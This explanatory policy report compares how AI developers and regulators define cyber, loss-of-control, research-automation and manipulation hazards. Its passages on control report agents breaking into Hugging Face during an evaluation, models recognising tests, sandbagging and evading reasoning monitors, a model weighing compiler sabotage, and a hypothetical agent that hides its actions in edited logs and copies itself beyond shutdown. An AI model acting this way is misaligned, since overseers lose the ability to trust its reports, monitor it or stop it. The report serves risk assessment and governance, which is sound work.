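OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it turned unknown flaws in both into working attacks.

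This is strong evidence that Astra can find new flaws in well-defended software. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail, and two products aren't "many". Experts led these assessments, and the company doesn't specify how much they helped. Its summary of the finding also claims less than the definition requires. The summary omits "critical" and "all severity levels", and says that Astra can work across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps.

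OpenAI may well have evidence it didn't publish, since details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. It also based the conclusion on the investigation as a whole. But an outsider can't reproduce the judgement from the definition and the published results.

OpenAI changed how it developed Astra before settling on the model's rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company slowed down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, after setting new safety requirements, and encrypted saved copies of the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models even when they are used only inside the company. Two days after announcing the rating, OpenAI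 released Astra with restrictions on advanced cyber work, after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In November, it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical under the same framework.

### Steps or hours?

A government needs its own measures to check a company's cyber rating. The UK's AI Security Institute uses two. One is the number of steps of an attack that an AI agent completes in a simulated network. The other is a time horizon, which estimates the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, where length means the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

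Counting the steps an agent completes treats cyber capability as the ability to carry out an operation from start to finish. The agent has to use what it learns at each step in the next one and recover from mistakes. But the steps are unlikely to be equally hard. If the first nine steps take an expert ten minutes each and the tenth takes a day, an agent that completes only the first nine looks closer to success than it is.

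A time horizon counts the full time a person would need for the hard step, so it treats capability as the difficulty of the work a model can do. But a task can take a person a long time because it is tedious, which may not make it harder for a model. Success on separate tasks also doesn't prove that a model can combine them into an attack.

A simple calculation shows how the two can diverge. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, the agent completes each with probability $p$, and it has to stop at its first failure. It finishes the attack with probability

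$$p^{30}$$

and on average completes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{30} p^k$$

steps. If $p$ is 95%, the agent completes about 15 steps on average and finishes 21% of the time. If $p$ rises to 99%, it completes about 26 steps and finishes 74% of the time. An improvement of four percentage points on short tasks would look modest in a table of test scores, but it would turn an occasional success into the usual result. Real agents can retry a step, and failures aren't independent, so the numbers are only illustrative.

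The success rate an attacker needs also matters. An attacker who can try a thousand companies may accept a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, while one who wants to disable a particular power station may get only one attempt. A horizon measured at 50% reliability would understate the danger to the companies and overstate the danger to the power station.

Both measures mainly address autonomy, one of the five dividing lines. Neither measures uplift, because neither involves a human attacker whose performance could improve. A high step count also doesn't show that the model could beat a "hardened" target, unless the simulated network has defenders who notice and respond. The Institute's results can support a claim that a model has reached tier 2 or 3, but no set number of steps or hours marks the start of either tier.

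The Institute intends to monitor models' reasoning during cyber evaluations, but when it tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to the system card. Without a summary, it is harder to tell whether an agent understood a step or got past it by luck.

### Does a model that refuses still count?

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber were both rated High, but in OpenAI's tests Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that GPT-5.6-Cyber was also trained to be better at some specialised tasks, so refusals don't account for every difference between the models. The shared rating doesn't show that a stranger could get far more help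 from GPT-5.6-Cyber than from Sol.

One could instead rate only what a model does for the people who have access to it. OpenAI's 2023 framework was closer to this, because the version with safeguards had to score "medium" or lower before release. The public would learn more from such a rating about the product it can use. This approach would also avoid treating a tool for finding and fixing flaws as a weapon. Labels create problems for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards it added for Astra may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ailabwatch adds that a company can withdraw a model it hosts itself, and that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone manages a large attack.

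The case for rating the capability itself is that safeguards are less permanent than the ability they restrain. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but it leaves about one request in twelve for the company's other protections to catch. A thief who stole the model's weights could remove the refusals altogether. A rating based on release would also leave out the risk that, during the developer's own tests, a model attacks a target without being asked to, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

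These arguments favour rating capability first and recording access separately. Google does roughly this. It first compares the model with the company's cyber level as if there were no safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, considering who will have access and what other public models can do. Only the first result has a named level, so people are likely to quote that one.

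It is less clear how these definitions should account for the benefits to defenders. OpenAI says it worries that a High model could upset the balance between attack and defence, but its definition includes only what the model can do, and a model that finds flaws could shift the balance either way. Google recommends fairly moderate protection against theft for models at its cyber level, partly because automated defences could adapt if someone stole one. Google's threshold of "additional expected harm" could be read as a net figure that subtracts the attacks defenders prevent. But then a model's level would depend on who got it first and how quickly they installed patches, and a dangerous model could become safe within months without any change to the model itself.

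Defensive benefits are easier to weigh when a company decides who gets access. OpenAI offers most defenders a tier called Daybreak Blue and reserves its specialised cyber models for Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised work such as testing exploits. Fuller labels would therefore be "Critical capability, vetted customers only" for GPT-6 Cyber and "Critical capability, advanced cyber requests restricted" for the public version of Astra.

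## What do "autonomy" and "loss of control" mean as hazard categories?

When an AI agent breaks into a network that nobody told it to attack, its developer could classify the incident as cyber offence. The developer could also put it in a category that companies and governments have variously called autonomy, misalignment and loss of control. But autonomy describes something a model can do, misalignment describes something it tends to do, and loss of control describes a situation in which people can no longer stop it.

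### Five things under a few names

Suppose a university gives an AI agent a month to run a climate simulation. The agent works for three weeks without asking for help. It can rent servers with the project's credit card and start copies of itself on them. To finish sooner, it cancels other researchers' computing jobs, which nobody wanted it to do, and edits the logs to hide this from the administrators. They find out and close its account, but by then copies are running on rented servers and nobody can find them all.

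| What the words can refer to | Type | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| Working for a long time without help | Capability | Autonomy, long-range autonomy |
| Copying itself, or acquiring money and computing power | Capability | Autonomous replication, self-replication |
| Pursuing goals that its developer or user didn't intend | Propensity | Misalignment |
| Deceiving people or avoiding monitoring | Capability, but doing so unprompted is a propensity | Stealth, deception |
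| People can't reliably direct, modify or stop the system | Outcome | Loss of control |

Any of these can occur without the others. An agent could work alone for a month and remain obedient throughout. People can also lose control of a simple program that has no ability to plan. In 1988 a student released what is now known as the Morris worm, which spread through the early internet much faster than he had intended, and he couldn't stop it.

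"Autonomy" is the most overloaded of the names. In the OECD's incident form, it means the degree of human control, while developers use it to mean an ability. A company that reports a "highly autonomous" model might mean that the model is skilled, or only that nobody is checking its work.

### How the definitions differ

The EU Code defines loss of control by its outcome and lists possible causes, which include both abilities and tendencies. In practice, a signatory spends most of its effort on abilities, because it has to divide the risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The European Commission also has signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. A company can make a reasonable guess about when its models will be good at hiding their actions, but it would struggle to predict when people will lose control of one.

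OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same outcome as the EU but lists fewer causes. It omits self-replication and resistance to goal changes, and it lists self-improvement twice. It also adds California's clause on autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft.

That clause changes what the category means. Suppose a thief tells an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts and leaves it to work. The agent is doing what he wants, and he can still direct it or shut it down at any time. This hardly looks like loss of control under the EU's wording, but it does under OpenAI's, because the agent carries out the theft autonomously.

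OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control don't mention crime at all. They describe how competent and how stealthy a model is:

- A tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has heavily prompted it to.
- A tier 2 model is roughly as good as an expert at long, complex work. It can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts.
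- A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control.

The tiers describe levels of ability. OpenAI's examples for tier 2 include a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", so a model could reach that tier without ever having misbehaved on its own initiative. The tiers are also based on the assumption that competence and stealth rise together. A model that did expert-level work but always gave itself away in its reasoning would meet only half of the tier 2 definition, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would rate such a model. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

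The 2023 version of OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework had a category called "model autonomy", which version 2 split up. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under version 2, the tracked categories were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Most of the rest of model autonomy moved into research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack. Autonomous replication and adaptation covers surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources. Two more research categories, "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming in tests) and "undermining safeguards", combine an ability with the propensity to use it.

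The Frontier Model Forum's term "advanced autonomous behavior" also covers both a propensity, acting against human intentions, and a capability, rapid self-improvement. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports measurements of the model's behaviours under the heading "Loss of Control Risk", so it uses the name of an outcome for evidence about propensities.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive systems, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Reliance and access are affordances, meaning they depend on how a model is deployed, so Anthropic could move a model below the threshold by removing its access, without retraining it.

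The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives the narrowest definition, limiting "loss of control" to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A system that ignored its operators for a few hours and then obeyed them would not qualify.

The university's agent shows how much the choice of definition matters. Leaving aside how large the harm would have to be, the definitions would probably apply at different points in the story:

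| Definition | It could copy itself but hasn't | It cancels other people's jobs | Nobody can shut down the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No, though the ability is a source of risk | No, because people can still stop it | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No | Only if it evaded its controls | Yes |
| OpenAI, autonomous replication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes, because nobody intended this | Yes |
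| Anthropic, sabotage opportunities | Depends on its access and how much people rely on it | As before | As before |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if there is no clear way to regain control |

Most of the definitions apply once nobody can shut down the copies, although Anthropic's still depends on what the agent can access and how much people rely on it. A regulator trying to prevent that situation would have to use the earlier columns, where the definitions agree much less.

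### How Google changed its category

Google has revised this part of its framework more than any other, and the revisions show how a company can change what a category means while appearing to track the same danger.

| Date and document | Name | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, version 1.0 | Autonomy | Acquiring resources and sustaining copies of itself | Critical level for misuse |
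| February 2025, version 2.0 | Deceptive alignment | Two levels of situational awareness and stealth | Critical levels, but exploratory |
| September 2025, version 3.0 | Misalignment | The same two levels | "Illustrative only" |
| April 2026, version 3.1 | Machine learning R&D and misalignment | The lower of the two levels | Tracked level with its own assessment process |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) classed autonomy as a misuse risk. A model reached the critical level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company worried that criminals could use such a model for almost anything and that a lack of money or computers wouldn't limit it. The framework mentioned systems that act against humans only as a possible addition to later versions.

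Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework removed the autonomy domain. According to a footnote, Google thought its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and its threat models for misuse suggested that autonomy needed no extra safeguards at release and only fairly modest protection against theft. The company's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains the new section by noting that the first version had focused mainly on misuse.

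The new section was headed "Deceptive Alignment", which Google defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. Researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a model that behaves well in training because this serves some other goal it has. Google set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", or working out which steps would help reach a goal. At level 1, a model is good enough at working out where and how people are using it (situational awareness) and at getting around basic oversight (stealth) that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At level 2, Google can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's reasoning.

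Now that these levels have replaced autonomy, replication no longer counts by itself. A model that openly rented servers and filled them with copies of itself would have met the 2024 autonomy level, but it wouldn't meet either of the new levels, because both require stealth. Google's claim to have covered "most" of the advanced risk is fair if the worst dangers come from models that hide.

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) presented version 3.0 as accounting for new threats, including models that try to stop people from shutting them down. But the two levels were already seven months old, and Google had weakened their status by calling them illustrative, giving no criteria for acceptable risk, and leaving misalignment out of its list of risk domains because the work was exploratory. Google also changed its description of monitoring a model's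 reasoning from "an effective mitigation" in version 2.0 to "one possible mitigation".

Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives two reasons for treating models that speed up AI research as a misalignment risk too: they might take actions that nobody directed, and companies would probably build them into their own development work. Google therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company, where a misaligned model could do damage before the public had access to it.

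Version 3.1 merged the two subjects into one domain. Google lists the merger among its changes but does not explain it. In Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI presumes that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. That fits Google's earlier remark that skill at AI research may indicate a greater ability to undermine human control.

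Google kept the old level 1 almost word for word as the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" tracked level. It introduced tracked levels, which include its lower level for CBRN, to spot less extreme risks sooner. Once a model's abilities reach the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the misalignment risk, including from sensitive internal uses. It can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

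The framework no longer has Level 2, so it has no named level for a model that can defeat monitoring. Stealth also no longer leads to a critical level, because the only critical levels in the merged domain concern AI research. A model that was mediocre at machine learning would stay at the tracked level however good it became at deceiving its overseers. OpenAI's tiers, as written, handle this better because stealth counts at every tier.

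Frontier Risk calls the tracked level "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached it, although this may be the most important tracked level to get right. Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "cannot rule out" makes the threshold depend on Google's knowledge as well as on the model, so a better test could move an unchanged model below the threshold.

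In October 2026 Google had to apply the level to Gemini 4 Argon. Google reported, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the level. Since the level is itself defined by what Google can't rule out, the finding contains the same hedge twice, and a reader can't tell how worried to be. thezvi also writes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This ability sounds uncomfortably close to the level Google had dropped six months earlier.

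Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents the assessment under yet another name, in a chapter called "Loss of Control". The chapter at least separates the meanings, with one part on capability levels, another on the overall risk of losing control, and another on the model's alignment, including whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions.

### Grading a loss of control

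Most of these definitions treat loss of control as binary, so an agent that ignores a stop command for ten seconds falls in the same category as one that nobody can ever switch off.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, divides loss of control into three degrees based on severity and persistence. Roughly, a "deviation" does limited harm and people can correct it, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but eventually ends, and a "strict" loss of control is severe and effectively permanent.

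Suppose an agent that clears payments between a country's banks starts rejecting every attempt to change its settings. For six days nobody gets paid and pharmacies can't buy medicine, and several hundred people die. Engineers then cut the power to its data centre and bring back an older system. This is a bounded loss because people regained control, even though the harm was terrible.

Suppose a research agent copies itself to rented servers in a dozen countries and pays for the servers by writing product descriptions. Hosting companies delete the copies they find, but new ones appear, and some are still running three years later. The agent has done little harm beyond taking some work from freelance writers.

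The second case is harder to grade, because its low severity suggests a deviation but its persistence suggests a strict loss. It does far less harm than the first, yet it better fits the EU Code's description of loss of control, since people have tried and failed for three years to shut the model down. It doesn't fit naturally on a single scale from mild to severe. Separate scores for severity and persistence would be more awkward to quote but would lose less information.

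The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) includes a severity scale. At Level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, "corrective measures" don't work, and there is harm at scale with few options for containing it. Neither invented case fits completely, since a corrective measure eventually worked in the payments case and the wandering copies haven't done harm at scale. California's reporting rule would separate the two cases more crudely, because it covers a loss of control only if somebody is injured.

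Duration also makes a grade hard to assign when officials need it most. On the third day of the payments crisis, grading the loss as bounded or strict would have meant predicting whether the engineers would succeed. The start of a loss may be unclear too. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. If a bank follows an agent's advice a little more often each year until its staff can no longer do the work themselves, there may be no particular day on which they lost control.

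### What a developer can find out before release

A capability definition is practical because a developer can test for it before release. Evaluators can put a model in an isolated network, give it a credit card with a small limit, and see whether it sets up a copy of itself. The objection is that this catches harmless models along with dangerous ones, because the skills a model needs to maintain a website for a month without help are mostly the skills it would need to maintain itself. As models improve, every leading model may meet the definition, which would then no longer help a company decide which of them needs the strictest controls.

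A false alarm may still matter little if it leads only to closer monitoring, which is roughly how Google uses its tracked level. It would matter much more if a capability alone blocked a release, because a company would then have to withhold any model that was good at long tasks, however it behaved.

Defining the category by outcome avoids false alarms of this kind and captures what people fear. But a developer can confirm the outcome only after it has happened, and perhaps not even then, because someone has to try to shut a system down to find out that people can't. Until it receives the order, an agent that would resist shutdown looks just like an obedient one. Learning from events is tolerable for the mildest grades, where the harm is limited and the lesson is useful, but it would be useless for a strict loss of control because there would be no later chance to apply the lesson.

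A propensity definition seems to offer a compromise, since it asks whether the model actually tends to misbehave and developers can look for this in advance. One problem is rarity. Suppose a model tries to escape its controls once in every 10,000 tasks and evaluators watch it do 1,000. Even if it behaves exactly the same in tests as in use, and the tasks are independent, the chance that they see nothing is

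$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

A company that then used the model for a million tasks a day should expect about 100 attempts daily. The evaluators tested the model honestly and it hid nothing, but nine times out of ten they would have reported no attempts.

The more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The rate was higher in tests of resistance to shutdown and in tasks with a lot of autonomy. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it means that good results are least reliable in the situations that matter most for loss of control. Kumari's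 *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's report that its models did alter their behaviour in some scenarios where they recognised an evaluation.

In a passage quoted by thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon decided against sabotaging a compiler, a program that turns code into software. Its stated reason was that it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason gives little assurance about what the model would do when it was confident that nobody was watching, although an evaluator could record the decision as good behaviour.

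A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens definitions based on capability. Anthropic's risk report, in Kumari's account, raises the possibility that models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on dangerous-capability tests, either on instruction or by their own choice. They might do so, for example, to improve their chances of release or to reduce the monitoring they face. A low score for stealth could then come from a model that isn't stealthy or from one that is stealthy enough to fake the score. A capability test therefore relies on an assumption about propensity, namely that the model is trying, which evaluators don't need to make when they weigh a chemical or count the processors in a data centre.

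Developers can reduce this dependence by training a copy of the model to do its best on the dangerous task, or by rewarding it for success. This works better for measuring abilities than tendencies, because it deliberately changes what the model is inclined to do. More realistic tests help with both. Anthropic says it is working on making tests more realistic, but that its measures of whether a model has recognised a test are imperfect.

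The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that evaluation before release can't be the main means of control. It wants developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, handle incidents and keep renewing each model's permission to operate. This would catch many tendencies that tests miss. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to start monitoring before release, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation. Monitoring can also fail in the same way as testing. If a model can detect when someone is reading its reasoning, and can hide its plans with an acceptable loss of performance, the people monitoring it may see nothing unusual until they try to switch it off.

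## Is the automation of AI research a hazard of its own?

AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, can appear on a list of severe dangers even when it goes exactly as a developer planned, unlike loss of control, which describes something going wrong. It may be the only entry on these lists that companies are openly trying to bring about. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals.

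The worry about automating AI research is that it would bring every other hazard sooner and leave less time to respond, even though faster research doesn't injure anyone directly. Suppose a model can help novices with one step of making a weapon, and one that can help with every step is a year away at the usual pace of progress. The safeguards take nine months to build, so the company finishes with three months to spare. If progress doubles, the dangerous model arrives after six months and the safeguards are three months late. At five times the usual pace, the model arrives in about ten weeks. AI might speed up work on the safeguards too, but it would speed up legislatures and hospitals much less.

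### Where each vocabulary puts it

OpenAI makes "AI self-improvement" one of its three tracked categories. It separated the category from model autonomy in 2025, arguing that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration was a distinct risk and that the tests for it were different. The category still fits awkwardly beside the other two. OpenAI gives more frequent terrorist attacks as the risk at the High level for biology and chemistry, but it names no harm at that level for self-improvement. It says that acceleration may be starting by then and that its investments in safety and security need to be well advanced, so the High level works more like a deadline for OpenAI's own preparations. OpenAI names a harm only at the Critical level, where new risks could emerge faster than its oversight can find them.

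Google uses the term "ML R&D", for machine learning research and development, and puts it in the same domain as misalignment. It calls ML R&D capabilities a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" because they could lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or wider effects on society. It recommends stronger protection against theft for a model that fully automates AI research (security level 4 on a scale borrowed from RAND) than for models at its critical levels for the misuse risks of CBRN, cyber and manipulation (level "2+"). Google reasons that a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen model to reach capabilities far beyond the others on Google's list.

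Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in "key domains", which include AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For now it evaluates only AI research, which is easier to assess and could by itself make the other threats develop very quickly. A model that transformed weapons research but was mediocre at machine learning could therefore fit the threshold's description without Anthropic testing for that ability.

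The EU Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one of many sources of systemic risk, and the Frontier Model Forum includes rapid self-improvement in "advanced autonomous behavior". The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave this ability out of their definition of catastrophic risk. A model that doubled the pace of AI research would meet that definition only if it, or a model it helped to build, could contribute to one of the kinds of conduct the laws list. The OECD's definition of an incident also excludes the ability, because no harm has happened yet.

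### Replacing people, or going faster

Some of the developers' thresholds are based on whether AI is equivalent to human researchers, and others on how much faster AI progress has become.

| Threshold | What it measures | Where the line is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Equivalence to people | As much impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
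| OpenAI, Critical, first route | Equivalence to people | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" |
| OpenAI, Critical, second route | Speed | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google, automation | Equivalence to people | Full automation of any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Google, acceleration | Speed | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of a model's use |
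| Anthropic, first route | Equivalence to people | Full replacement of all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, second route | Speed | Double the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation |

Similar thresholds can differ on cost. A model that could do all of a company's research at four times the cost of its staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. Google's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous, because it could mean one team or every team.

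OpenAI summarizes its Critical level as "fully automated AI R&D", but a company could meet the second route to that level with people still doing some of the work, if progress were fast enough. The second route also gives a late warning. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that progress was running at five times its 2024 pace, it would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic's wording lets it act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

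By "double", Anthropic means twice the rate of progress, or two normal years of progress in one. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years in one would therefore bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Some readers of version 3.0 wondered whether the company meant doubling its researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) changed the wording in April to make clear that it did not.

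### Why ten times faster can mean less than twice as fast

The distinction between productivity and progress matters because research includes work that AI may not speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on scarce chips. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. If the tasks follow one another, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

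If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.8. Researchers could truthfully report that their coding goes ten times faster while the company's overall speed-up stays below Anthropic's doubling. Even if AI did its half instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.

A third possible measure, the share of research that AI leads, doesn't track either of the other two. Progress wouldn't accelerate if an AI system led 90% of the work at the speed of the people it replaced. An AI system that led none of the research could still make every researcher much faster by writing their code. None of the thresholds in the table uses this measure, though one of the most widely quoted figures of 2026 is based on it.

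### The readings of 2026

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In its system card that month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The two statements are compatible because, if the 26% refers to time, the formula would give a speed-up of only about 1.35, less than a doubling, even if Claude's share took no time at all.

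OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI's High threshold is equivalence to a mid-career engineer, so the announcement alone doesn't show that the company has crossed it. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous "recursive self-improvement", another name for the far end of this category, "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

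These accounts all came from the companies themselves, but on 5 November METR published a more independent 11-week study of Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

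Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they deserve much less weight than the benchmark scores. The two could still be consistent, because the formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 when just over half of the work becomes 12 times faster. That is only an illustration, and METR didn't find significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so the rest of the work may speed up too.

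The thresholds give quite different verdicts on METR's findings:

- Anthropic would probably be past OpenAI's High threshold. One good assistant could hardly make a researcher 12 times as productive, or even four times.
- It would also seem to be past Google's acceleration threshold, since nearly doubling a historical rate is "substantial" in any ordinary sense.
- It would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, and short of full automation as Google or Anthropic defines it. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants.
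- Its own doubling threshold is the hard case, because 1.9 is just below the line and the interval extends well above it.

Better data might not settle the last of these. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. The index may also exaggerate real improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check. Diario Popular reported that METR's broader range for the acceleration was 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be a modest speed-up or one that clearly passes the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promising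 a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's work either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the removal partly on commercial grounds and partly because explaining what drives the speed-up could help other companies accelerate. The second reason resembles the case for keeping details of biology tests private, but here the company also has a financial interest in secrecy.

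### A category or a cause?

There is a good logical case for treating research automation as a cause of harm within other categories. If faster research produces a model that helps someone make a virus, the resulting deaths already count as biological harm, and listing them under "self-improvement" as well would count them twice. Faster research can also bring defences sooner, and OpenAI says it wants to use its automated researcher to work on aligning AI with human intentions. If a company reported a "self-improvement hazard", it might only be describing better software for its staff, with no added danger.

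The practical case for a separate category looks stronger. Teams that test for biological weapons or hacking look at what the current model can do, so they are not well placed to notice that the next model will arrive in half the usual time. If a taxonomy treats research automation only as a source of other risks, each team can take it into account without anyone being responsible for measuring it.

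The evidence on automated AI research also differs from the evidence on other dangers. For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own evaluators to draw out a model's abilities. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does itself, so it can also use records of its own progress, which a benchmark run on a finished model can't provide. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research, but found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Its current policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

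Another reason is timing. According to The Indian Express, unreleased internal models were behind the acceleration that METR described, so a check just before public release would come too late. Google's reviews cover high-risk use inside the company, but not further development. OpenAI is stricter in that it halts development of Critical models, but for self-improvement at the High level it requires only security controls. ailabwatch tentatively wished that using such a model internally would also trigger safeguards against misalignment.

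A separate threshold for automated AI research could set the timing of tests and safeguards for the other hazards, without implying a separate kind of harm. A company that measured a doubling in the rate of progress would test for weapons and hacking capabilities twice as often and start work on safeguards earlier. Google already allows for something similar. If the rate of progress suggests that its safety margin is too small, it may run its early-warning tests more often or change the scores that trigger a closer look, but it doesn't commit to doing so at any particular rate.

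## Why is manipulation in some lists and not in others?

The EU Code gives manipulation more prominence than some developers do, although it gives AI research automation less. It requires signatories to assess manipulation, whereas OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025 and Google calls its own threshold for it exploratory. Manipulation also isn't one of the Frontier Model Forum's three consensus domains. Much of the disagreement arises because people change each other's minds all the time, usually harmlessly, so a company has to decide which kinds of influence are dangerous before it can measure them.

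### Four words for influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the aim and offers facts and reasons that the person is free to reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. An influence operation is an organised campaign to sway public opinion, usually by people who hide their involvement.

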